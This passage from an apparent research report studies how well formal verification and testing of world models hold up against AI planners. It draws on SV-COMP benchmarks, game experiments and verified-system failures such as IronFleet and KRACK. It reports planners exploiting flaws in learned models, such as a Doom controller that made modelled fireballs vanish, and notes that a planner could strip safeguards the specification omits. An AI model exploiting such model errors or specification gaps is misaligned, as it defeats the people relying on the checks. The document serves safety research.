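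UAutomizer and the related tools UTaipan and UKojak refine by counterexample. When UAutomizer finds a false alarm, it works out why that run is impossible and excludes every other run that is impossible for the same reason, rather than splitting cells. CPAchecker also uses CEGAR, but combines it with several other methods, so its results don't measure refinement alone. Symbiotic relies mainly on running programs with symbols in place of specific inputs.

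| Tool | Solved | Correct but unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 736 | 10 | 19,106 (52%) |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 930 | 4 | 13,836 (38%) |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 347 | 5 | 19,892 (55%) |

UAutomizer came first despite solving fewer tasks than CPAchecker because proving a program correct earns twice as many points as finding a defect, and the scoring keeps large categories from dominating. The last column includes crashes and unsupported features as well as runs that hit a limit, so it overstates how often refinement failed.

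CPAchecker averaged about 40 seconds on the tasks it solved and UAutomizer about 57, far below the 900-second limit. Given its average, CPAchecker can have spent more than 450 seconds on at most 9% of those tasks. The second half of the time limit therefore added few solutions, and doubling the limit would probably add few more. If verification times for AI plans followed the same pattern, a developer could set a fairly short limit without rejecting many plans that would pass under a longer one.

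The three tools made very few mistakes. UAutomizer wrongly certified 3 of the 11,835 tasks whose programs violated the property, about one in 4,000, and CPAchecker certified none. The scoring encourages this caution because a wrong proof loses 32 points, while a correct one earns 2. A newer tool, iekke, produced 22 wrong proofs in the concurrency category alone.

An error rate of one in 4,000 may still be too high if a strong planner is searching for plans that pass. If a verifier approved unsafe plans at UAutomizer's rate, a planner that submitted 4,000 independent unsafe plans would get one approved on average. Requiring proofs from two tools would cut the rate to about one in 16 million if their errors were independent, but they may not be, because many tools rely on the same solver libraries.

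### What decides whether refinement succeeds

Results vary widely between types of program, which the averages don't show. This table gives scores from SV-COMP (2026) as a percentage of the maximum. The scores include penalties and give extra weight to proofs, so they aren't the share of tasks solved. Mopsa is included for comparison because it uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with types of approximation its designers chose in advance instead of using false alarms to find new ones.

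| Programs | Tasks | CPAchecker | UAutomizer | Mopsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product lines | 597 | 99.8% | 66% | 66% |
| Linux drivers | 2,318 | 65% | 62% | 78% |
| "Hardness" set | 6,789 | 64% | 5% | 3% |
| Hardware designs written in C | 1,224 | 17% | 6% | 4% |
| Large Linux drivers | 8 | 25% | 0% | 88% |
| Intel TDX module | 836 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The length of a program matters less than how much of it the property depends on. A driver may have thousands of lines, but a rule such as "never release a lock you don't hold" depends on little more than the state of the lock. In a hardware design, many bits can affect one another at every step, so the tool can leave out much less. This probably explains part of the gap between drivers and hardware designs. The Intel TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from their host computer, is the closest of these to a large industrial system, and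 the tools made almost no progress on it.

Finding the right distinctions matters at least as much. Suppose a robot moves boxes one at a time, and its specification is that it never holds more than one. The detailed model counts the boxes picked up and the boxes put down. A tool that adds the distinctions "one picked up", then "two picked up", then "three picked up" needs another round of refinement for every box. A tool that compares the two counts establishes that they are equal at the start of each trip, which proves the plan safe for any number of boxes. A longer planning horizon therefore adds verification work only for the first tool.

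The choice of method can matter a great deal. On the "Hardness" set, CPAchecker earned 64% of the points and UAutomizer 5%, though both use counterexamples. Mopsa, which uses fixed approximations, did even worse on that set, but it proved seven of the eight large drivers correct in 390 seconds in total, while CPAchecker proved two and UAutomizer none. Eight programs are too few to support a general claim, but they show that fixed approximations sometimes handle size better than refinement does.

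### Checking a proof that someone else has found

The verifier may have less to do if a planner submits a suggested set of cells with its plan. SV-COMP tests a similar idea. A tool that claims a program is correct usually has to supply a *witness*, which records facts that would help another tool reconstruct the proof. Tools called validators then try to confirm the witness.

UAutomizer's validator settled 74,061 of 105,754 such witnesses, averaging about 39 seconds each, not much less than the 57 seconds UAutomizer averaged when solving tasks from scratch. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, settled 52,863 at about 2.5 seconds each, with no recorded errors. Validation and solving covered different mixes of tasks, so comparing their times is rough, but it suggests that a hint saves a lot of work only if it supplies the hard part of the proof in a form the checker can use.

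Beyer and Strejček say the organisers cut the time limit for validating these witnesses from 15 minutes to 5 to encourage tools to produce witnesses that are substantially easier to check. An AI developer could likewise set a short time limit for checking the cells that a planner proposes. The planner would then do more of the computation needed to find the right distinctions.

### Models closer to AI plans

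The software figures don't transfer directly to models with probabilities. Chadha and Viswanathan give algorithms for Markov decision processes and limits on the algorithms' running time, but they don't report benchmark timings. For these models, the computation required also depends on how accurately the verifier has to estimate the total risk.

Suppose the specification allows a 1% chance of failure, the true chance in the detailed model is 0.9%, and a coarse abstract model gives an upper bound of 3%. The verifier has to reduce the overestimate from 2.1 percentage points to 0.1. If the overestimate shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, the cells must be 21 times narrower. A uniform grid with three variables would then need about 9,300 times as many cells, though refining only some cells may require far fewer.

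Neural-network controllers cause a different problem, because each output usually depends on most of the network. In a common type of network, each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a controller adds the outputs of two such units, one receiving x and the other −x. If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a model that treats the units separately allows a total of 2. The true maximum is 1, because only one unit can be active at a time. If the limit is 1.5, the verifier raises a false alarm, which splitting the range at x = 0 removes.

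One split is enough here, but a network with 50 units whose activity is uncertain can have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of active and inactive units. Whether refinement is practical depends on how many of those combinations the proof has to separate.

Classical planning uses refinement to guide search rather than to prove safety. *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (Tan, Tenenbaum and Mansinghka, 2022) describes a method by Seipp and Helmert that applies CEGAR to plans found in a coarse abstraction. The cost of the abstract plan gives an optimistic estimate of the distance to the goal, which helps guide the search for a real plan even if refinement stops early. A safety verifier that stops early has to refuse the plan, so good results in planning wouldn't show that safety proofs take equally little computation.

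Tan and colleagues also note that such methods had so far been limited to true-or-false variables. Their air-travel example shows why numeric variables are harder to handle. A plane may take off only if its fuel exceeds the burn rate times the number of passengers. With a burn rate of 10 and one to four passengers, an abstraction that groups the values of each variable separately needs fuel boundaries at 10, 20, 30 and 40. An abstraction that uses the whole condition as a predicate needs only one true-or-false variable to decide whether the plane can take off.

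### Measuring cost against planner capability

Neither Microsoft's tests nor the competition varies the strength of a planner. Both use fixed programs that nobody selected by searching for whatever scored highest in a flawed model. The competition also lets teams run their tools on the tasks and fix bugs before the final evaluation, so the same tools may do worse on unfamiliar programs. The published results include outcomes and running times but not the number of splits, so they don't show whether refinement stopped early or came close to rebuilding the detailed model.

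A direct test would change only the planner and keep the domain, detailed model and verifier the same. One suitable domain is three connected water tanks. If each tank's level is a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 100 and each of three valves is either open or shut, the detailed model has about 8.2 million states. The experimenters could check all of them, so they would know which rejected plans were actually safe.

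The experiment could run as follows:

1. Use one planning algorithm with budgets of 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 candidate plans.
2. At each budget, collect the 100 best-scoring plans from separate searches at each of three lengths, such as 10, 20 and 40 actions. Fixing the length separates the effect of longer plans from the effect of harder search.
3. Give every plan to the verifier twice, once starting from the original coarse model and once keeping the splits from earlier plans. Stop each run after 15 minutes.
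4. Record the splits, final number of cells, seconds, peak memory and outcome, along with the plan's margin and the variables it uses.
5. Repeat the test with random plans of the same lengths, and with planners that must keep 5 cm below the limit.

The main result would be a graph of splits and seconds per accepted plan against the search budget. If both levelled off, giving the planner more search would not keep raising the cost of refinement in this domain. If the number of cells kept rising towards 8.2 million, refinement would be losing its advantage over checking the detailed model directly. Comparison with the planners that have an enforced margin would show how much of any increase came from plans that run close to the limit.

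The graph must include time spent on rejected plans. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 plans in 10 seconds each and reaches its 900-second limit on 10 others. The accepted plans average 10 seconds, but the total time per accepted plan is 110 seconds. If stronger planners caused more time-outs, the average over accepted plans alone could stay flat or fall while the total time per accepted plan rose.

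The main test would need 3,000 verifier runs, or at most 750 hours of processor time. One full run of the 2026 competition took about nine years of processor time, over a hundred times as much. The experimenters could also run the accepted plans in a richer simulator that includes pipe pressure, which the verifier's model omits. This would show, for each search budget, how much computation the proofs took and how many of the accepted plans burst a pipe.

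## Experiments with planners in imperfect world models

When the "world" is a computer program, such as a game or a physics simulator, researchers can measure how much a flawed model harms a planner's performance. They let the planner choose actions in the model, carry out those actions in the original program and compare the results. They can also find out exactly where the model is wrong, which is rarely possible outside a computer.

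### Playing Doom inside a learned model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran an early experiment of this kind on a task from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Using 10,000 games of random play, they trained one neural network to compress each screen image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller using only these predictions and tested it in the real game.

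In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the modelled monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, whereas a player would see only the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber thought this access made the model's flaws easier to find, which is a reason not to give a planner access to the internal state of the model used to evaluate its plans.

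Adding randomness to the model's predictions, through a setting called *temperature*, made its flaws harder to exploit. At higher temperatures, the modelled fireballs move less predictably.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The first row isn't clean evidence of exploitation, though, because at a temperature of 0.10 the modelled monsters never fire, and any controller would do well. The scores at 0.50 are so similar that they may have the same cause. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, and so is the change in temperature from 1.00 to 1.15, where the score in the model fell while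 the real score rose.

Added randomness resembles over-approximation because the controller has to survive a wider range of fireball paths, but that range is not guaranteed to include the real ones. At 1.30, the added randomness made the model so hard that the average real score dropped to 753. The scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 139 steps instead of 556, so someone who mainly wanted to avoid early deaths might still choose that setting.

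### Game rules written as code

Given a game's rules and some sample games, language models can now write a world model as a program that computes the result of any move. A common way to check this *code world model* is to play games at random and see whether the code reproduces the result of every move. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asked whether code that passes is good enough to plan with. The planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations in the model and concentrates on the moves that have gone well so far.

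The check worked on small games with complete written rules. Two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models each wrote five programs for each of three games: a larger version of noughts and crosses, a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board called army5x5a, and an abstract board game called Trike. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed. Their accuracy was usually no lower in the planner's own games than in the random ones, and never more than 0.8 percentage points lower. Aguilar Martín also tested one passing program for ordinary noughts and crosses on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

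Random play was also likely to expose important extra rules. Of five rules added to Connect Four, the three that mattered a great deal to a good player each decided between 12% and 38% of random games, so a modest sample would almost certainly include games decided by each of them. The check fails only if a rule matters in positions that good players reach and random players don't.

### A tie-break that random play seldom reaches

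Army5x5a had such positions. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, and the game stops after 100 moves if neither has done so. Random players usually capture a general by chance before then, but good players often manoeuvre until the limit. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that awards these games to the player with more pieces.

The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. According to the paper, it decides about half of competent games. This looks too high, because the tie-break can only decide games that reach the limit, and the paper reports that 43% of competent games did so in one test and 27.5% in another. Even 27.5% is far above the 2.5% for random games.

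In the main experiment, a planner that lacked the tie-break played against one with the full rules. Each examined 600 continuations per move. For comparison, two planners with the full rules played each other. Each match had 2,400 games, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Planner's model | Win rate against the full rules | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 0.495 | 0.475–0.515 |
| No tie-break | 0.404 | 0.384–0.424 |

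The missing rule therefore lowered the win rate by 0.091. Without the rule, a planner treats running down the clock as a safe draw, even when it has fewer pieces and is about to lose. Fewer than 1% of the positions it visited involved the missing rule, so a planner can lose even when its model is right about more than 98% of the positions it visits.

For that test, Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete program by hand to differ from the true game only in the tie-break. In a second test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the tie-break rule. Nine passed the check, all on samples that happened to contain no game decided by the tie-break. Ten failed on samples that did contain one, and the last failed because of an unrelated mistake. The nine that passed had a win rate of 0.345, which was 0.154 below the fair baseline, probably because they also contained other small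 errors. Programs written from the complete rules all passed, and their win rate was only 0.024 below the baseline.

### The missed-rule formula

The chance that random testing overlooks a rule can be calculated from the rule's *rarity*, r, which is the share of random games that trigger it, and the number of test games, N.

1. Each random game leaves the rule untouched with probability 1 − r.
2. The games are independent, so all N of them miss the rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ.
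3. If they all miss it, the incomplete program passes, and the planner that uses it loses the *play cost*, which was 0.091 here. If any game triggers the rule, the program fails and nobody uses it.

The expected harm is therefore

harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

The tie-break rule decides a fraction r = 0.0253 of random games. With 40 test games, the chance of missing the rule is about 36%, and the expected harm is 0.033. With 200 games, the chance of a miss falls to 0.6%. Keeping that chance below 1% takes about 4.6/r games. That is 180 games for this rule, 4,600 for a rule that decides one random game in a thousand, and 4.6 million for a rule that decides one in a million.

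The formula averages over programs that pass and programs that fail. With more testing, fewer incomplete programs pass, but each one that does still causes the full 0.091 loss in play. The first two steps are exact, whereas that loss has to come from an experiment and could differ for another planner or opponent.

Aguilar Martín treated the play cost as roughly constant when the move limit changes. To see why that might hold, the study counted how often games reached the limit when the planner was playing and when the moves were random, with 120 games for each figure:

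| Move limit | Random games that reach it | Planner's games that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44% | 18% |
| 60 | 13% | 24% |
| 100 | 7% | 28% |

A later limit makes the tie-break much rarer in random play but doesn't make the planner any less likely to reach it. Testing is therefore less likely to find the omission, even though it remains about as harmful.

These figures also allow a rough comparison between the random player, which does no search, and the planner, which has a fairly strong search. With a limit of 100 moves, the planner is four times as likely as the random player to reach the positions the model gets wrong, but with a limit of 30 it is less than half as likely, presumably because good players often win quickly. A stronger search can therefore make a player more or less likely to reach an omission, depending on where the omission lies.

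The paper proves that, for any planner of this kind, a faulty model can lower the win rate by no more than the probability that the search uses the wrong part of the model at some point in a game. If the planner plays two games with the same random choices, one with the correct model and one with the faulty one, the games are identical until the search uses something the faulty model gets wrong. If that never happens, the result is the same, and if it does, the results differ by at most one win. A search that examines more positions will usually use more of the model, so this limit tends to rise with the search budget. The actual drop in win rate need not rise with it, and Aguilar Martín didn't measure the drop at different budgets. Repeating the match with 100, 600 and 3,600 continuations per move would show whether it does.

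### One game from a trusted planner

Random testing mostly covers positions that a good planner never reaches. Aguilar Martín uses a second purpose-built game, Beacon, to show how much a better choice of test games can help. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the only safe move on each turn, and any other move loses at once. Players who know their own type always survive all eight turns, but two random players both survive only once in 65,536 games. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed.

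The faulty model for this game was correct except that it reversed the opponent's type in the final round. It passed a test of 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 checks, which was likely because that many random games have a 97% chance of never reaching the final round. A planner using this model lost all 1,200 of its games, although two planners with correct models always draw. When a game played by a trusted planner replaced one of the random games, the test found four errors and rejected the model.

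The trusted planner needs the true rules to play its game and to show where the model is wrong. A game designer has those rules, but the owner of the water tank would have to test fast closures on a real pipe to learn them.

A related theorem, about the part of a model that infers hidden information, shows how little such a test says about other planners. Suppose half of the N test games are random and half come from the trusted planner, and the developer finished the model before drawing them. If the test finds no errors, then with 95% confidence the trusted planner would encounter one in at most about 6/N of its games. For 8,000 test games that is 0.075%. A different planner gets a guarantee only from the random half, and the limit grows by a factor of

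bᵈ

where b is the largest number of choices at any turn and d is the largest number of turns in a game. Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, has three choices and up to eight turns. The factor is 6,561, which pushes the limit above 100%, so the test guarantees nothing. A developer who switches to a stronger planner would have to generate new test games with it.

Rejecting a model also doesn't repair it. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 the incomplete rules for army5x5a along with 40, 120 or 200 sample games, and let them revise their code against fresh games. None of the 120 resulting programs contained the tie-break, although most of the samples included games it had decided. The error messages had not shown the models the correct results. Aguilar Martín fixed this and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 still omitted the rule, though nine got nearly everything else right. When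 the written description included the tie-break, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly at the first attempt. The paper leaves open whether stronger models could infer it from examples. In these experiments, a person had to notice what was missing and write it down, as with the pressure in the tank's pipe.

These are small games by one author, who chose the tie-break because random play rarely reaches it. They show that such a gap can exist and how large a test must be to find it, but not how common such gaps are. The sampled test also falls well short of the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Trying to prove that the code matched the true rules would have exposed the missing tie-break, however rare it was, but trying to prove that the code matched its written description would not have, because the description also omitted the tie-break.

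### When looking ahead is worse than a simple rule

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares planners in a simulated software project. Shipping features adds technical debt, which causes bugs. The score after 12 steps is the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the debt. The planner uses its model to simulate every sequence of actions a few steps ahead, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

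| How actions were chosen | Steps ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Planning with verified code | 3 | 7.5 |
| A simple rule with no model | 0 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

The last planner used a language model instead of a fixed program to predict the result of each action, and it did worse than acting at random. Two differences complicate the comparison with the code. The software treated an action as having no effect if the language model's reply was unreadable, so the planner's score of zero reflects formatting failures as well as wrong predictions. The planner also looked only two steps ahead, because planning one episode already took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the code.

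Schwoebel and colleagues ran a wider comparison that didn't have the problem of unreadable replies. They trained several kinds of model on 10,000 recorded steps and planned with each. Planning with the verified code scored 7.5, compared with 5.7 for a lookup table, −2.6 for a neural network and −7.4 for a linear model. The neural network was right on 70% of the test steps that resembled its training data. Another learned model was right on 75% of them and scored 5.6. How often a model is right is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will do with it.

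To count as "verified" here, the code only has to run, satisfy some declared constraints on a set of test cases and, optionally, pass a review by a second language model. When a small language model wrote the code, every program passed these checks, but none was fully correct. Schwoebel and colleagues also built the framework they were testing. Their results support planning with an accurate program, but not assuming that a program is accurate because it passes the checks.

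They also measured what happens as a world model takes in more detail. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote code for worlds with different numbers of interacting rules:

| Interacting rules | Test steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 25% |
| 16 | 15% |

So more detail made the world model less accurate even before verification. Each figure comes from only three programs. Larger language models could probably handle more rules, and writing a large world model as separately checked modules might also help, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

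When nobody has the true rules, a developer can have the program written several times and look for disagreements between the versions. In 900 comparisons across 30 programs, Schwoebel and colleagues found that every program that disagreed with the majority was wrong and that every error caused a disagreement. But comparing programs can't reveal an omission from the written rules, because every program shares it.

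Another experiment supports testing a model with deliberately chosen actions. The experimenters listed 108 possible versions of the software project's rules, including the true one, and tried to identify it by watching what happened. Random actions never identified two of the five versions tested, because they seldom built up enough debt to show its effect on bugs. Choosing each action to rule out as many candidates as possible identified all five, in 11 steps on average. The outer loop that looks for missing variables could use the same approach, but only after someone has thought of the candidates.

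### Wider search in learned models

Several experiments from 2026 use models that learn to predict a robot's or simulated agent's surroundings from images. A few of these experiments vary how much the planner searches, and they mostly find that more search helps at first but then makes little further difference.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports the largest improvement, on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. With the model and scoring rule unchanged, a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. Stopping to observe and replan also helped. It gives the planner a chance to correct a bad prediction before it does much damage. In a maze task, a small search with replanning succeeded 89.6% of the time, against 77.1% for one large search, though it examined only about a fifth as many action sequences.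 On the block task, however, the single large search did better.

*IMWM* (2026) helps explain why more search can be so useful. Replacing a learned model with the real simulator, while keeping the planner's search budget the same, barely improved performance overall and lowered it on one task. The planner had been failing mainly because it didn't find good plans, so better predictions alone couldn't help much.

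In other experiments, the benefit of more planning levels off. A planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) improves a plan in repeated steps. Its success rate rose up to eight steps, then stayed about the same. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that planners could stay competitive with much smaller searches than usual, although the search budget they needed varied with the model and the task. A developer may therefore be able to limit search without losing much performance, which would also give the planner fewer chances to land on an error.

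None of these four papers reports that a larger search made a planner less successful, but four papers on similar tasks are weak evidence that it never does. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* states that its planner, which trained inside a fixed model, can exploit that model's errors. Further training on new data reduced but did not eliminate the problem. Looking further ahead, which is different from trying more plans at the same depth, hurt planners with little data in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

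Whether a world model's error matters depends on how it changes the ranking of plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes exploitation as a "value inversion", in which the model ranks the worse of two options higher. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models on a navigation task called TwoRoom and found that planners did best with the least accurate one. The models' prediction errors were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves, and planners using them succeeded 80%, 14% and 26% of the time, respectively.

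A later paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traces that odd result to the way the planner scored its plans. When the planner used a learned estimate of whether it could reach the goal from a predicted position, it succeeded 88% of the time with the most accurate model, more than with any of the three models before. With a less accurate model, it succeeded 34% of the time using the learned estimate and 70% using a simpler score. That model's predictions had drifted too far from real situations for the learned estimate to be reliable. A developer who improves the scoring rule may therefore also need a better world model.

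A simple test, which *Search or Scoring?* credits to research on machine translation, shows whether a failure comes from the search or from the model. The experimenter takes a plan known to work and scores it in the model. If it scores higher than the plan the planner chose, the search failed to find a good plan. If it scores lower, the model scores a worse plan above it, and searching harder won't help. In the water tank example, the ten-second closure would score below the sudden one, so the fault is in the model.

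These experiments reward reaching a goal and contain no separate hazard like the burst pipe, so higher success rates don't show that the plans became safer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that a model may keep everything it needs to predict rewards and still lose a variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Rare accidents would also be hard to detect. One of the block-pushing comparisons used 144 episodes, and even if none had ended in an accident, that would only support the claim that the accident rate is below about 2%.

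## Deployed systems that failed through what their models left out

In the game experiments, the researchers chose which rule to leave out, but formally verified software has had omissions that no experimenter introduced. Its developers prove that a program meets a specification, given assumptions about the network, disk, processor and users. Those assumptions act as the program's world model. Other people then try to make the program fail, exploring behaviour that the proof may not cover, as a capable planner might.

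### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a *protocol* to stay in agreement when messages get lost or machines crash. Programmers often get these protocols wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs of their code.

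They read the source code for assumptions that might be false. They also ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and simulated disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they tried bugs known from unverified systems too. After more than eight months, which included a specific search for protocol mistakes, they had found none in the protocols. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

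| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover crashed |

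Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and some also returned wrong data. The connecting code and the other parts at the edge of the proof typically totaled only a few hundred lines.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool could have invalidated the whole proof, because the tool accepted any program if the prover crashed. The IronFleet download included incompatible libraries that caused such a crash. A verifier for AI plans would need to reject any plan without a completed proof, including when the prover crashes.

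IronFleet's specification had a less obvious gap, because it didn't require protection against duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the program's protection by changing seven lines, and the changed program still passed verification. In a banking system, one deposit might then count twice. The original program did have the protection, and its developers said they had known that the specification didn't require it and didn't regard this as a bug. The gap would be more dangerous if an AI planner took the developers' place, because a planner asked for the fastest program that met the specification would have a reason to remove the protection.

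Fonseca and colleagues turned this into a test for specifications. Their tool disables parts of a program at random and checks whether the damaged program still passes. On three functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the gap. An AI developer could test a plan verifier the same way, by altering safe plans in ways that should make them unsafe and checking that the verifier rejects them.

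### Repairs that exposed the next limit

Three of Verdi's bugs came from the same situation, in which a server goes offline, misses some requests and has to catch up:

1. After about 200 missed requests, the catch-up message was too large for the receiving server's buffer, and that server crashed.
2. After about 2,500, the message was too large for the network to carry, and the sending server stopped responding to its clients.
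3. After more than 500,000, the sending server ran out of a type of working memory called the stack while preparing the list of missed requests, and crashed.

Fonseca and colleagues found the third bug after applying fixes for the first two. It caused a crash in a function generated from verified code. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used.

IronFleet avoided the message-size problem because its developers limited the size of the data, which let them prove that every message would fit in a network packet. Of the three systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its connecting code. With only three systems, that could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that modeling more of a system's surroundings leaves fewer gaps in the verification.

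For contrast, the researchers also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems. Twelve of them, about 2%, were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This suggests that verification prevents a kind of mistake that experienced teams still make. Bug totals for the verified and unverified systems aren't comparable, because the unverified ones have many more features and users. A protocol proof would also leave most of the sampled bugs uncovered. Storage and management tools accounted for 70% of the sample.

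Many developers verify only a design and then write the code by hand. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells software testing, discusses code based on a formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. It argues that such code is only as sound as the assumptions of the people or language models that write it. It also claims that working without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs. Similarly, the machines or people carrying out an AI plan may depart from the plan that the verifier checked.

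### A compiler with a verified core

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a verified core and some unverified parts around it, so testers can compare verified and unverified code within one compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used a tool called Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

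"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's silent mistranslations came from six bugs in its unverified front end, which processes the source code before the verified stages. One of them made the compiler treat −1 as greater than 1 because it compared them as unsigned numbers.

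Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In one example, the instruction contained −44,432, but the minimum it could hold was −32,768. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain, the assembler, would reject such numbers, and it did. This check outside the model caught the omission before it could do harm, as a monitor might while an AI plan is running.

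Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it run faster. They found bugs in those stages in every other compiler they tested. Csmith concentrates on those stages, and they used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, so this is good evidence that the proof helped. This evidence covers only the kinds of program that Csmith generates, which don't include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

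Testing had exposed a gap in CompCert's proof, and its main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the verified part to include some of the error-prone conversions between number types. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

### Two sound proofs and a broken Wi-Fi protocol

WPA2 is the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi connections. A device and a router first exchange four messages, called a *handshake*, to agree on a key, which they then use to encrypt data. Each encrypted message uses a number called a *nonce*, which must never repeat with the same key.

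In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake in the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 produces a secret key. Separate proofs showed that the encryption is secure if nonces, numbers meant to be used only once with a given key, never repeat. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could still read encrypted messages by making a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the nonces. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the handshake proof seemed to be correct. That proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out the attack.

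The attack depended on a device installing the same key more than once. Each installation reset the nonce, so nonces repeated. This didn't contradict the proofs, because the handshake proof didn't cover key installation and the encryption proofs assumed that nonces never repeat. Nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent repeats. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building large world models from modules, and WPA2 shows that someone must also prove that each module satisfies the assumptions of the others.

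Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the 2005 model:

- It didn't represent the properties of the encryption, so repeating a nonce had no consequences.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter could only increase.
- It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence and left out the alternative steps that allow a counter to reset.

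Any one of these omissions was enough to hide the original attacks. A modeller who corrected only one or two would have obtained another successful proof, with no sign that others remained. Adding one variable exposed the danger in the water tank example, but for WPA2 the outer loop would have had to add several details together before the proof failed.

The first repairs to the protocol were also incomplete. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed both their own earlier countermeasures and the one the standards body had adopted. As with Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, blocking the known attack had left similar ones available.

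Cremers and colleagues built a more detailed model that included the handshake, the encryption, the renewal of group keys and a power-saving mode. They assumed that any repeated nonce reveals the key, rather than modelling exactly how much an attacker could learn from each repetition. This over-approximation kept the model simpler and still allowed a sound proof. The model exhibits the attacks when unpatched. After adding two of the proposed patches, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the device and router correctly identify each other.

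The proof needed about 70 intermediate and final results, called *lemmas*. All but three could be proved automatically, in about two hours on an eight-core computer. Two lemmas about repeated nonces took nearly all of that time, because the software had to consider every combination of cases in which a device or router sends an encrypted message. The detail missing from the 2005 model therefore accounted for most of the computation in the new one. Two hours is very little for a protocol so widely used. Deciding what to include from a standard of more than 3,000 pages was probably harder, and Cremers and colleagues had the published attacks to guide them.

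The model of the Wi-Fi standard still excludes faults in individual products. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept sending data after a device had disconnected, contrary to the standard. The proof about the standard remains valid despite this vulnerability, named Kr00k, but it doesn't protect people whose devices contain such a chip.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Its proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the compiled instructions as well. The team lists the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the following:

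- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, are correct.
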